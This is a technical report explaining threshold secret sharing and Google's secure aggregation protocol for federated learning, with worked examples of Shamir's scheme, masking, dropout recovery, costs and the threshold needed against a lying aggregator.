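# Threshold secret sharing in collaborative learning: limiting an aggregator to sums over a minimum number of parties

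## Why updates are hidden, and how a secret is split among many parties

Collaborative learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a coordinating server, the aggregator, which combines them into a better shared model. The best-known form is federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016 for mobile phones. The raw data stays on the phone, but the changes sent to the aggregator can reveal a surprising amount of it.

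Secure aggregation protocols let the aggregator learn the sum of all participants' updates but no individual update. Many of them use an older cryptographic technique, threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares so that any t shares can rebuild it and fewer than t reveal nothing about it. The secret is usually a key that hides one participant's update. The participants hold the shares, so the aggregator can uncover a result only when at least t of them cooperate.

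### One round of training

The basic procedure comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). The aggregator randomly picks a fraction of the participants and sends them the current parameters, the numbers that define the model. Each of these participants uses its own data to work out how the parameters should change to reduce the model's errors, and returns an update, a vector with one entry per parameter. The aggregator averages the updates, giving more weight to participants with more data. It then applies the average to the model and starts the next round.

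In the simplest variant, FedSGD, a participant takes one training step, and its update is one gradient, a list of slopes showing how the error changes with each parameter. In Federated Averaging, a participant takes many steps before reporting. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, which matters a lot when participants are phones on slow connections.

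*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that ran Federated Averaging on Android phones. A phone took part only while it was idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and the server invited a few hundred phones to a typical round. The next-word model for Google's keyboard had about 1.4 million parameters. Training it took 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each, over five days, and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. Google has since built a different kind of system, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), that relies on trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor designed to keep out even the machine's operator.

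The aggregator needs only two totals to compute a weighted average: the number of training examples across all participants, and the sum of their updates, each multiplied by the number of examples it was computed from. Secure aggregation is possible because the aggregator doesn't need to see any individual update.

### What a single update reveals

The keyboard is also the standard example of how an update can expose a user's data. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, considered a model that receives the last typed word as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at that word's position and 0 everywhere else. Common networks of this type have at least one parameter per word that affects the output only when that word is the input. If a user never typed "biopsy", the parameter for that word had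 no influence on the error, so its entry in the update is zero. If the user did type it, the entry will normally be non-zero. Anyone who holds the update can therefore list the words the user recently typed just by looking at which of these entries are non-zero.

Larger language models leak in much the same way. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, distinguish two designs. Some models use one table of vectors for reading tokens (words or fragments of words) and another for predicting them, and the non-zero rows of the reading table's gradient still correspond to the tokens in the training text. Other models use one table for both jobs, so every row receives some gradient, and an attacker has to solve a least-squares problem over the largest rows to find the tokens in the text.

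Attackers can recover whole sentences from a gradient, not just a list of tokens. *DAGER* (2024), an attack by Petrov and colleagues, uses the fact that the gradient of an early layer is built from the vectors of the tokens in the batch. The attacker checks whether each vocabulary token's vector lies in the space that the gradient spans, then repeats a similar check for longer and longer sequences. According to Shrikanth and colleagues, the method recovers text from batches of up to 128 sentences. It stops working once the batch contains about as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension, the length of its internal vectors, because the gradient then spans the whole space and every token passes the check.

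McMahan and colleagues expected less trouble with images. They noted in 2016 that a sum of many gradients from a dense network, one without a separate parameter for each word, would be harder to attack, though they did not rule out attacks. But Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94 to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, together with their labels, from one round's update. The attacker only observed the update and did not interfere with training. The result is for FedSGD, where the update is a single gradient. An update from Federated Averaging is the net effect of many steps and so a less direct record of the data, but it would be unwise to treat that as protection.

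With secure aggregation, the aggregator in the keyboard example would learn that somebody in the group typed "biopsy", but not who. How much an aggregator can still infer from a sum is a separate and serious problem.

### Aggregators that look and aggregators that lie

The attacks a protocol must withstand depend on how the aggregator behaves. An honest-but-curious aggregator follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn what it can from everything it receives. Examples are a company that runs the published code but keeps its logs, and an intruder who can read the server's memory but not change its programs. Google's 2019 production system offered formal protection only against this kind of adversary.

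A malicious aggregator may also lie, withhold messages or send different messages to different participants. Phones generally cannot contact one another directly, so everything they exchange passes through the aggregator, which can tell one participant that Bob has dropped out and another that he is still there. It can also invent participants, which is called a Sybil attack. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the extreme case, in which the server impersonates every other participant to one victim, collects all the shares that the victim hands out, and rebuilds the victim's secrets alone. The paper's remedy is a public-key infrastructure (PKI), a trusted directory that ties each participant to a key, so that the aggregator cannot pose as somebody else. The aggregator can also tamper with the model itself.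 When Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi allowed their attacker to manipulate the parameters, it recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred images.

Some of the n participants may collude with the aggregator by giving it everything they hold. If n_C of them collude, the aggregator starts with n_C shares of every secret, so a threshold of n_C or less protects nobody. It also knows the colluders' updates, so it can subtract them from the sum and see the total of the other participants' updates.

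Honest participants can also drop out, meaning that they stop responding before the protocol ends, because the battery runs low or the Wi-Fi fails. In Google's production system, between 6 and 10% of phones dropped out on average, and the server typically invited 130% of its target number. At these rates, a protocol that needs every participant to finish is unworkable. If 300 phones each fail independently with probability 6%, the chance that all of them finish is 0.94 to the power 300, or roughly one in a hundred million.

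So the protocols should not require every participant to cooperate, but they must require more than one, since otherwise a single colluder could reveal everything.

### Shamir's scheme

Cryptographers faced this dilemma in storing keys long before federated learning. A key kept in one place can be lost, but each extra copy gives a thief another chance to steal it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduced the standard solution, which divides a secret into n pieces so that any k of them determine it and any k − 1 reveal nothing about it. George Blakley independently found a different scheme the same year. With n = 2k − 1 pieces, the owner can lose k − 1 of them and still recover the key, while a thief who obtains k − 1 learns nothing about it.

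Shamir introduced the problem with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. This would take at least 462 padlocks, with 252 keys for each scientist. A scheme based on polynomials requires each scientist to hold only one number.

Later work mostly uses t for Shamir's k. In this report, t always means the number of shares that suffices to rebuild the secret, but usage varies between papers. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a survey of cryptographic collaborative learning, uses t for the number of colluding parties that a scheme withstands, so rebuilding the secret takes t + 1 shares in its notation.

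The scheme uses the fact that two points determine a line, three points a parabola, and in general t points with different x-coordinates determine exactly one polynomial of degree at most t − 1. All arithmetic takes place modulo a prime p that is larger than both the secret and the number of parties. The numbers 0 to p − 1 then form a finite field: one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) and never leave the set. To share a secret s, its owner picks t − 1 random coefficients between 0 and p − 1 and forms

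f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹ (mod p).

The secret is the value at zero, f(0) = s. Party 1 receives f(1), party 2 receives f(2), and so on up to party n, but no party receives f(0).

To rebuild the secret, t parties pool their points. They do not have to work out the whole polynomial, because Lagrange interpolation gives its value at zero directly as a weighted sum of the shares:

s = Σ λᵢ · f(xᵢ) (mod p), where λᵢ is the product of xⱼ / (xⱼ − xᵢ) over all the other parties j in the group.

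The weights λᵢ depend on which parties take part, not on the secret, so an aggregator that rebuilds hundreds of secrets from the same group of parties can compute the weights once and reuse them. Bonawitz and colleagues use this in their 2017 protocol to reduce the work of rebuilding n secrets from the order of n³ steps to n².

Here is the scheme with small numbers: p = 31, t = 3 and the secret 7. The owner draws the random coefficients 3 and 5, so that f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x². The first party's share is f(1) = 15. The second is f(2) = 33, which leaves 2 modulo 31, and the third is f(3) = 61, which leaves 30. For parties 1, 2 and 3 the weights are

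- λ₁ = (2 · 3) / ((2 − 1)(3 − 1)) = 3
- λ₂ = (1 · 3) / ((1 − 2)(3 − 2)) = −3
- λ₃ = (1 · 2) / ((1 − 3)(2 − 3)) = 1

and the weighted sum is 3 · 15 − 3 · 2 + 1 · 30 = 69. Since 69 = 2 · 31 + 7, the result is 7.

Any other three parties can also recover the secret. Parties 4 and 5 hold f(4) = 6 and f(5) = 23. If parties 2, 4 and 5 combine their shares, their weights are 10/3, −5 and 8/3. Dividing by 3 modulo 31 is the same as multiplying by 21, because 3 · 21 = 63 = 2 · 31 + 1, so the weights become 24, −5 and 13. The weighted sum is 24 · 2 − 5 · 6 + 13 · 23 = 317, which is again 7 modulo 31.

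### Why two shares out of three are worthless

Suppose parties 1 and 2, who know the scheme, combine their shares, 15 and 2, to try to find the secret. Any guess s gives them a third point, (0, s), and exactly one polynomial of degree at most 2 passes through all three points. The guess 7 gives the true polynomial. The guess 20 gives 20 + 30x + 27x², which also equals 15 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2. Each of the 31 possible secrets has its own polynomial, and because the owner drew the coefficients uniformly at random, all 31 are equally likely, so the two parties learn nothing about the secret from their shares.

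If the secret is s, the missing third share must be s − 8 modulo 31, so each value of s from 0 to 30 gives a different value for that share. The same argument works for any threshold t, because exactly one polynomial fits t − 1 known shares and a given candidate secret.

The argument holds however much computing power the conspirators have, which is unusual in cryptography. It requires that coefficients can be zero and that the arithmetic is modular. If the owner allowed only true parabolas, parties 1 and 2 could rule out 28 as the secret, because the straight line through their two points meets the vertical axis at 28. If the arithmetic used ordinary integers, party 2 would hold 33 and know that 33 = s + 2a₁ + 4a₂ for some whole numbers a₁ and a₂. Since 2a₁ + 4a₂ is even, s would have to be odd, so this single share would leak one bit of the secret.

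Each share is as long as the secret, so sharing a key takes far less data than sharing an update. Splitting a 256-bit key among 1,000 participants produces 32-byte shares, or about 32 kilobytes in total. Splitting an update with a million 16-bit entries would produce about two gigabytes. Google's 2017 protocol therefore shares only keys, which the participants use to generate the masks (random-looking vectors added to the updates).

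### Adding secrets without opening them

Secure aggregation also needs shares to be additive. When two owners share their secrets with the same parties, and each party adds the two shares it holds, the results are shares of the sum of the secrets. Benaloh (1987), in *Secret Sharing Homomorphisms*, identified this property in several schemes, including Shamir's. It holds for Shamir's scheme because the sum of two polynomials f and g of degree at most t − 1 is also a polynomial of degree at most t − 1, and its value at zero is f(0) + g(0).

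A second owner shares the secret 4 using g(x) = 4 + 2x + x². The five parties then hold the following numbers, modulo 31.

| Party | Share of 7 | Share of 4 | Sum of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 30 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 6 | 28 | 3 |
| 5 | 23 | 8 | 0 |

Parties 1, 2 and 3 publish only the last column. Using the same weights as before, 3 · 22 − 3 · 14 + 18 = 42, which is 11 modulo 31. This equals 7 + 4, and the parties obtain it without reconstructing either number.

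The published sums reveal nothing else, though this is less obvious. Parties 1 and 2 still have their separate shares of both secrets, and now they also see party 3's total, 18. Benaloh proved that this does not help them. In the example, they could have worked out the 18 from their own totals, 22 and 14, and the announced result, 11. They know, as everyone now does, that the two secrets add up to 11, but every way of splitting 11 into two numbers modulo 31 fits their shares equally well.

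For this to work, the prime must be larger than the largest possible sum. Otherwise the total wraps around, so that modulo 31 the secrets 20 and 15 would add up to 4. All the helping parties must also add shares of the same secrets. If party 3 left out the second owner's share and published 30 instead of 18, the result would be 23, which is not the sum of any of the secrets. When phones join and drop out, much of the work is getting everyone to agree on which secrets to include. Multiplication does not work the same way as addition, because the product of two polynomials has a higher degree and takes more points to determine.

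### Helpers and contributors

Three parties had to cooperate to open the total of 11, a sum over two secrets. Three parties would also be enough to open a sum over a thousand secrets, or a single secret. Requiring a minimum number of parties to help unmask a result therefore does not by itself ensure that the result includes data from a minimum number of parties.

In Benaloh's main application, a secret-ballot election, the voters and the tellers are separate groups. Each voter splits a vote (0 for no, 1 for yes) into shares for n tellers, each teller adds up the shares it receives, and any k tellers can publish the tally. The number of tellers does not depend on the turnout, so if only one person votes, k tellers will publish that person's vote even if they are honest.

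In collaborative learning, the same phones usually both send hidden updates and help unmask the sum, so it is easy to confuse the number of phones doing each job. The two groups are seldom identical, however. A phone may send its hidden update and then lose its connection, in which case its data are in the sum although it never helped unmask anything.

A protocol therefore needs a further rule about contributors, and the participants have to enforce it because the aggregator is the party under suspicion. In the 2017 protocol, each participant receives a list of those whose updates are in the sum and refuses to release any share if the list has fewer than t names. This check is separate from the threshold, though it uses the same number t. Bonawitz and colleagues list the minimum threshold and the minimum number of inputs in the sum in separate columns of their summary, and the two differ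 when participants collude with the aggregator. The sum still covers at least t participants, but if n_C participants collude, only t − n_C of the inputs are guaranteed to be honest. With 300 participants, a threshold of 201 and 60 colluders, any sum the aggregator learns includes updates from at least 141 honest participants.

In Google's 2019 production system, the server's work grew with the square of the number of participants, which in practice limited one secure sum to hundreds of phones. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore divided larger rounds into groups and let engineers set a minimum group size, k. The server added the group totals together without encryption, so a round with 1,000 phones in groups of 100 gave it ten separate sums, each over at most 100 people.

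## Google's 2017 protocol: masks that only enough participants can remove

Google's researchers developed their protocol by fixing one fault at a time. Bonawitz and colleagues began their 2016 paper with a scheme that hides every update perfectly but fails as soon as one phone disconnects. Their fix let the aggregator read the update of anyone whose message came late, so they fixed that too. The full 2017 paper follows the same order and adds security proofs, a defence against a lying aggregator and a prototype. Later papers usually call the protocol SecAgg.

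### Masks that cancel in pairs

The protocol works with integers, so each participant first rounds the entries of its update. All additions are modulo R, a number larger than any possible sum.

Every pair of participants then agrees on a random vector of the same length as the update. One participant adds this vector to its update and the other subtracts it, according to a fixed ordering of the participants. In a group of 500, each update carries 499 of these pairwise masks. When the aggregator adds up the masked updates, each mask cancels with its negative, leaving only the sum of the updates.

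A single masked update looks like a vector of uniformly random numbers. All the masked updates together look like random vectors with the same sum as the unmasked updates, so they reveal only that sum. Colluding participants can tell the aggregator which masks they share with an honest participant, but this doesn't remove the masks that honest participants share with each other.

Pairwise masking is older than federated learning. David Chaum's dining cryptographers networks used it in the 1980s to send anonymous messages, and Gergely Ács and Claude Castelluccia applied it to smart electricity meters in 2011. On phones, the first difficulty is exchanging the masks. To hide one update, each phone in a group of 500 would have to exchange hundreds of vectors as large as the update.

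Bonawitz and colleagues therefore let each pair of phones agree on a short seed, which a pseudorandom generator (PRG) expands into a full vector. Both phones get the same vector, and nobody without the seed can feasibly tell it from a truly random one.

The phones get their seeds by Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a standard way for two parties to create a common secret over a line that others can read. Each participant picks a secret key and publishes a public key computed from it. A toy version uses powers of 2 modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after division by 11 is kept. If Ana's secret key is 3 and Ben's is 4, her public key is 2³ = 8, and his is 5, the remainder of 2⁴ = 16. Ana raises Ben's public key to the power of her secret key and gets 5³ = 125. Ben does the same with hers and gets 8⁴ = 4,096. Both numbers have remainder 4, so 4 is their common seed. An eavesdropper sees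 only the public keys, 8 and 5, and with numbers of realistic size cannot feasibly compute the seed from them.

Each phone now sends only one public key to set up all its masks. As a result, anyone who learns a participant's secret key can recompute every pairwise mask on that participant's update, since the other public keys are not secret.

### When somebody drops out

Suppose Carla's phone loses its connection after exchanging keys but before sending its masked update. Each of the other phones has already added or subtracted a mask it shares with hers, and nothing cancels those masks. In a group of 500, one missing phone leaves 499 stray masks in the total, so the total is useless.

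The aggregator could ask each survivor for the seed it shares with Carla. But if any survivors drop out before they answer, the aggregator needs another round to collect the seeds that the rest share with the new dropouts. In the worst case, there are as many rounds as participants.

In Ács and Castelluccia's protocol for electricity meters, each remaining meter responded to dropouts by sending one vector that combined all its uncancelled masks. According to Bonawitz and colleagues, the protocol could not continue if another meter dropped out during this recovery step, and repeating the step could expose the remaining meters' data. The recovery vectors were also as long as the updates, which made further failures more likely.

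Threshold secret sharing removes the need for repeated rounds. Before anyone sends an update, each participant uses Shamir's scheme to split its secret key among all n participants. If Carla drops out, the aggregator collects t shares of her key from the remaining participants and rebuilds it. It then uses the key to compute the masks she has in common with them and removes those masks from the total. More participants can drop out during this recovery, as long as t remain to send their shares.

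### The message that arrives late

Carla may seem to have dropped out when her connection is only slow. Her masked update could then arrive just after the aggregator has collected the shares and rebuilt her key. The aggregator could compute every mask on the update, remove them and read it.

As Bonawitz and colleagues pointed out in 2016, the flaw defeats the protocol even against an honest-but-curious aggregator, which follows the protocol's rules. A malicious aggregator would not need to wait for a slow phone's update to arrive late. It could take Carla's masked update, tell everyone else that she had dropped out and ask for the shares of her key. With 500 participants and a threshold of 334, it could do this to 166 people in a single run.

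The remedy is a further mask that does not depend on the secret key. Each participant u draws another random seed, b_u, and uses it to generate a self-mask, which no other participant adds or subtracts. The masked update becomes

y_u = x_u + PRG(b_u) + Σ PRG(s_uv) − Σ PRG(s_uv) (mod R),

where x_u is the update and s_uv is the seed that u has in common with v. The first sum runs over the participants v that come after u in the ordering, and the second over those that come before.

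Self-masks don't cancel, so the aggregator needs help to remove them even when nobody drops out. Each participant therefore splits b_u in the same way as its secret key and hands out both kinds of share together. At the end, the aggregator must declare whether each participant's masked update arrived. The others then release their shares of that participant's b_u if it did, or of the secret key if it did not. An honest participant never releases both kinds of share for the same participant.

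If the aggregator declares Carla missing, it can compute her pairwise masks, but her self-mask still hides any update from her that arrives late. If it declares her present, it can remove her self-mask, but her pairwise masks with the other honest participants cancel only in the sum. To read her update alone, it would need t shares of her key and t shares of her seed. A lying aggregator might try to get both by telling half the group that she is present and the other half that she is gone. The version of the protocol designed for a malicious aggregator therefore needs a high enough threshold and a signed check that everyone has received the same list of who is present.

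### Three participants and one dropout

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each hold an update with a single entry, and they calculate modulo 100 with a threshold of two. Ana and Ben share the mask 41, Ana and Carla share 77, and Ben and Carla share 18. In each pair, the person whose name comes first alphabetically adds the mask, and the other subtracts it.

| Participant | Update | Self-mask | Pairwise masks | Masked update (mod 100) |
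|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 63 | + 41 + 77 | 93 |
| Ben | 30 | 9 | − 41 + 18 | 16 |
| Carla | 25 | 50 | − 77 − 18 | 80 |

If all three masked updates arrive, the pairwise masks cancel when the aggregator adds them up, and the total is 189, or 89 modulo 100. The aggregator then rebuilds the three self-masks, which total 122, and subtracts them to get −33, or 67 modulo 100. This equals the sum of the unmasked updates, 12 + 30 + 25.

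Now suppose Carla's masked update does not arrive. The aggregator has 93 + 16 = 109, or 9 modulo 100. Ana and Ben release their shares of both of their self-mask seeds, so the aggregator can subtract the self-masks, 63 and 9, which leaves 37. This total still contains the two masks that Carla's update would have cancelled. Ana and Ben also release their shares of Carla's key, which the aggregator uses to recompute those masks, 77 and 18. Subtracting them gives −58, or 42 modulo 100, the sum of Ana's 12 and Ben's 30.

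The aggregator can also use these numbers to remove some of the masks from each person's update. Ana's masked update without her self-mask and her mask with Carla is 93 − 63 − 77, or 53 modulo 100. Ben's is 16 − 9 − 18, or 89. Both results still include the mask that Ana and Ben share, which nobody has revealed. If that mask were 33, Ana's update would be 20 and Ben's 22. If it were 50, they would be 3 and 39. Any two updates that add up to 42 modulo 100 fit equally well.

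If Carla's 80 arrives after all, the aggregator can undo her pairwise masks and get 80 + 77 + 18 = 175, which is 75 modulo 100. That is her update plus a self-mask that could be any number from 0 to 99. Without self-masks she would have sent 30, and the same calculation would have given 25, her exact update.

### What the aggregator holds after each round

Against an honest-but-curious aggregator the protocol takes four rounds.

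| Round | Each participant sends | The aggregator then holds |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Two public keys | A list of public keys, which it passes on |
| Shares | One encrypted packet for every other participant, with a share of its secret masking key and a share of its self-mask seed | Packets that it forwards but cannot open |
| Masked updates | Its masked update | Vectors that look random, as does their total |
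| Unmasking | One share for each person: of the seed if that person's masked update arrived, of the key if it did not | Enough shares to remove the remaining masks from the total, and so the sum |

Each participant needs two key pairs because the aggregator may rebuild one of the participant's secret keys. One pair produces the masks, and the other encrypts the packets of shares. If Carla used a single key pair for both jobs and then dropped out, the aggregator could rebuild her secret key and open all the packets she had sent. Those packets contain the shares of her self-mask seed, so if her message arrived late, the aggregator could remove both kinds of mask from it.

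The 2016 version had no trusted key directory, so it relied on the aggregator to pass on the public keys honestly in the first round. Bonawitz and colleagues argued that this was tolerable because only a small piece of code had to be trustworthy, and outsiders could audit it. An intruder who broke into the server after the key exchange would gain nothing, even with a complete traffic log.

The effect of a phone dropping out depends on when it happens. In their account of Google's production system, Bonawitz and colleagues called the first two rounds the Prepare phase. A phone can drop out during this phase without harm, because the others add masks only for participants whose packets have arrived. Every masked update that arrives in the third round, the Commit phase, is included in the sum unless the whole run fails. In the Finalization phase, any phone may drop out as long as enough others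 stay.

Suppose 500 phones start a run with a threshold of 334. Of these phones, 480 complete the first two rounds, 450 deliver a masked update and 400 answer in the last round. The sum then includes 450 updates, 50 of them from phones that did not help to unmask it. The aggregator has to rebuild 450 self-mask seeds and the secret keys of the 30 phones that dropped out in the third round, each from any 334 of the 400 answers.

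The aggregator stops the protocol if fewer than t participants respond in any round. In practice, it waits a fixed time before counting responses. Participants also stop if the aggregator sends them fewer than t public keys or fewer than t packets, or if its list of contributors has fewer than t names. These checks work only because honest phones run the right software. The last round doesn't need such a rule, because if fewer than t participants send their shares, the aggregator cannot rebuild any of the seeds and the self-masks stay on the total.

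For an honest-but-curious aggregator with fewer than t colluding participants, Bonawitz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the conspirators learn only the sum of the other participants' updates. If fewer than t masked updates arrive, they don't learn even that. The proof shows that someone who knew only the conspirators' own data and this sum could fake everything they see. It swaps the real messages for fakes in small steps, none of which the conspirators could notice:

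- Encrypted zeros take the place of the encrypted shares that honest participants send one another, because the conspirators cannot decrypt them.
- Shares of zero take the place of the conspirators' shares of any secret that stays closed, because fewer than t shares look the same whatever the secret is.
- Truly random vectors take the place of masks whose seeds the conspirators don't know.

After the last step, the messages no longer contain the individual updates. Secrecy was perfect with truly random masks, but it now depends on the strength of the encryption, the pseudorandom generator and the key agreement.

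### What the protocol costs

A participant's work grows as O(n² + mn), where n is the number of participants and m is the number of entries in an update. The n² term comes from splitting two secrets into n shares each, since every share requires evaluating a polynomial whose number of terms grows with the threshold. The mn term comes from generating n masks of m entries each. The server's work is O(mn²) in the worst case.

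The designers were mainly concerned with communication, and wanted a phone to transfer at most twice as much data as it would without protection. They calculated that with 1,024 participants and updates of 2²⁰ (about a million) 16-bit entries, each phone would transfer 1.73 times as much, or about 3.6 megabytes instead of 2.1.

Little of the increase is due to cryptography. The sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can need 26 bits, and each masked entry needs 26 bits too because it can take any value the sum can. Bonawitz, Salehi and colleagues pointed out in *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) that this alone accounts for a factor of 26/16, or 1.625. The rest comes from the 7n − 4 keys and shares that each participant sends and receives, which total 229 kilobytes at 256 bits each.

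The size of the keys and shares doesn't depend on the length of the update, so they add proportionally less overhead for large models. With 2¹⁴ = 16,384 participants, the expansion factor is 3.62 for an update of 2²⁰ entries and 1.98 for an update of 2²⁴ entries. Each masked entry also needs extra bits to hold the sum, and this overhead is harder to reduce. If 1,024 participants compressed their updates to a single bit per entry, each masked entry would still need 11 bits, so the protocol would undo most of the compression.

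Bonawitz, Salehi and colleagues tried to recover this loss by choosing a smaller modulus and allowing a few entries of the sum to wrap around. Each participant first multiplies its update by the same random rotation matrix, so the entries of the sum roughly follow a bell curve. The server can then use the distribution of entries in the unmasked sum to estimate how often they wrapped around, and adjust the rounding for the next training round, without extra information from the phones. The method used only 8 bits per entry in an image-classification test with 100 simulated devices, ten of which took part in each round.

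### The 2017 prototype

Bonawitz and colleagues also built a prototype in Java to measure computing time. It used Diffie–Hellman on an elliptic curve, Shamir's scheme, and the AES cipher, which both encrypted shares and generated masks. They ran it on one thread of a Linux workstation with a 3.5 GHz Intel Xeon processor, and left out the signatures and checks needed to protect against a malicious aggregator. Each update had 100,000 entries of 24 bits. All simulated dropouts happened at the worst moment, after the participants had distributed their shares and before they sent their masked updates.

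The table gives server times averaged over ten runs. The number of masks is calculated from the protocol as one self-mask for each survivor plus one pairwise mask for each pair of a dropout and a survivor.

| Participants | Dropouts | Masks to recompute | Unmasking | Server total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 500 | 1.3 s | 2.0 s |
| 500 | 10% | 22,950 | 61.6 s | 62.2 s |
| 500 | 30% | 52,850 | 142.8 s | 143.4 s |
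| 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 | 3.3 s | 4.9 s |
| 1,000 | 10% | 90,900 | 179.3 s | 180.9 s |
| 1,000 | 30% | 210,700 | 412.4 s | 413.8 s |

The server has to remove one mask for each participant who stays to the end, but one mask per survivor for each participant who drops out. The first dropout in a group of 500 therefore nearly doubles the work, from 500 masks to 998. In the three runs with 500 participants, unmasking took an almost constant 2.5 to 2.7 milliseconds per mask, so the number of masks explains nearly all of the increase in unmasking time.

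Secret sharing accounts for very little of these times. Once the server has the Lagrange weights, rebuilding 500 secrets takes at most 250,000 multiplications. The slow part is expanding the short recovered keys into long masks. At 30% dropouts, the server has to generate 52,850 masks of 100,000 entries each, or more than five billion pseudorandom numbers.

When some participants drop out, the computing time for the others hardly changes. Each participant needed about 0.85 seconds in a group of 500 and 1.7 seconds in a group of 1,000, mostly to generate its own masks.

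Bonawitz and colleagues also ran the protocol between data centres in different places, without deliberate dropouts. The server took 14.7 seconds for 500 participants and 27.9 seconds for 1,000, including network delays and waiting, though times varied widely between runs. Each participant transferred about one megabyte.

The simulated dropout rates are probably a harsher test than they appear. Google's production system lost 6 to 10% of phones, but that figure includes phones that failed during training, before they were ready to report and secure aggregation began. Only phones that dropped out after distributing their shares and before delivering a masked update would have triggered the computationally intensive recovery.

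### Later measurements and use

The absolute times are now out of date, and they depended heavily on the software even then. *AHSecAgg and TSKG* (2023), which proposes a competing protocol, reports a server time of 9,422 seconds (more than two and a half hours) for SecAgg with 500 participants and 30% dropouts. That is about 66 times as long as Google's prototype took, even though the updates were half the length and both implementations had to recompute the same number of masks. A faster generator would shorten the time a great deal, and so would more processor cores, since the server can compute the masks independently.

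Later tests have better confirmed that dropouts slow the protocol down. In tests with 200 participants and dropout rates of 10, 30 and 50%, *LightSecAgg* (2021) found that SecAgg's total running time rose steadily with the dropout rate, because most of that time went to recovering masks at the server. Li, Beutel and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning in Flower*, also saw the server slow down when 5% of participants dropped out. Their Python version, Salvia, is a partial exception to the rule that secret sharing takes little computation, because the ready-made library they used for Shamir's scheme was one of the biggest bottlenecks, although they split each secret into only 51 shares.

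Salvia's settings also distinguish helpers from contributors. One parameter sets how many shares are needed to rebuild a secret, and another sets how many participants must still be available at the end. If fewer remain, the server and participants stop. An engineer can set the minimum as a number or as a fraction of the group, but if both are given, the software applies the less strict one.

By 2026, researchers no longer considered the original protocol competitive on speed. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) lists the protocol's theoretical complexity but leaves the protocol out of its timing tests, citing its "well documented inefficiency". Most of the faster designs either let each participant share keys with only a few others or change what the participants share.

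McMahan and Ramage (2017) wrote in *Federated Learning* that Google's server could decrypt the average update only if "100s or 1000s of users have participated", and that they expected to deploy the protocol soon. According to Google Research's *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, the protocol later handled all model updates and performance statistics for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that guesses which words a user wants to select. Google has since deployed a second generation of the protocol. But according to Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026), wider use was limited by the need for phones to stay online through several rounds of messages, which faster mask generation cannot remove.

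## How high the threshold must be when the aggregator lies

If the aggregator follows the rules, the threshold only has to exceed the number of colluders. With 20 colluders among 100 participants and t = 21, the colluders learn nothing from the 2017 protocol beyond the sum of the other participants' updates. This works because an honest-but-curious aggregator never asks for both of a participant's secrets, the self-mask seed and the secret key.

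A public-key infrastructure and authenticated encryption, which exposes tampering, limit what a malicious aggregator can do. Bonawitz and colleagues concluded that after the key exchange, it can only withhold messages and lie about who has dropped out. But if the threshold is too low, it can expose a party's update by telling different parties different lies.

### Counting the shares

The aggregator needs 2t shares to read Carla's update, t of her seed and t of her key. Each of the n participants, including Carla, holds one share of each secret.

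An honest participant releases only one of the two, whatever the aggregator tells it, so the n − n_C honest participants supply at most n − n_C shares. Colluders hand over both, which adds 2n_C. The aggregator can therefore collect at most

(n − n_C) + 2n_C = n + n_C

shares of Carla's secrets, and it cannot rebuild both if 2t > n + n_C.

Suppose 20 of 100 participants collude with the aggregator and t = 60. The aggregator tells 40 of the honest participants that Carla is present and the other 40 that she has dropped out. With the colluders' shares, it then has 60 shares of her seed and 60 of her key, just enough to reconstruct both. If t were 61, it would be one share short of each.

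Bonawitz and colleagues proved that the full protocol is secure under this condition and listed the lowest threshold for three kinds of attacker. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

| Who may cheat | Lowest threshold | Fewest inputs in a sum |
|---|---|---|
| Participants only | 1 | t |
| Aggregator only | ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 | t |
| Aggregator and fewer than a third of participants | ⌊2n/3⌋ + 1 | t − n_C |

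Participants colluding without the aggregator learn nothing at any threshold, because only the aggregator receives the masked updates. If the aggregator has no accomplices, n_C is zero and the condition becomes 2t > n. If fewer than n/3 participants collude with it, n + n_C is less than 4n/3, so any t above 2n/3 is high enough.

The last column reflects the separate rule that a list of contributors must have at least t names. Up to n_C of those names may belong to colluders.

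### Why everyone must see the same list

The inequality stops the aggregator from obtaining both of Carla's secrets, but it doesn't by itself ensure that the sum covers t people. Participants who receive different lists can together reveal far more keys than any one list would allow.

Suppose that 100 honest participants have delivered their masked updates, t = 51, and nobody compares lists. Each participant accepts any list with at least 51 names, so the aggregator can tell each one that a different set of 49 others has dropped out. In return it receives 100 · 49 = 4,900 shares of secret keys. Rebuilding a key takes 51 shares, so the aggregator can rebuild 96 keys.

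The 96 people are still safe because the aggregator cannot remove their self-masks. But it can remove the self-masks of the other four, since almost everyone has reported those four as present, and it can compute every pairwise mask they share with the 96. Only the masks among the four remain, and these cancel when the aggregator adds the four updates. It has then learned a sum over four people, although no participant accepted a list with fewer than 51 names.

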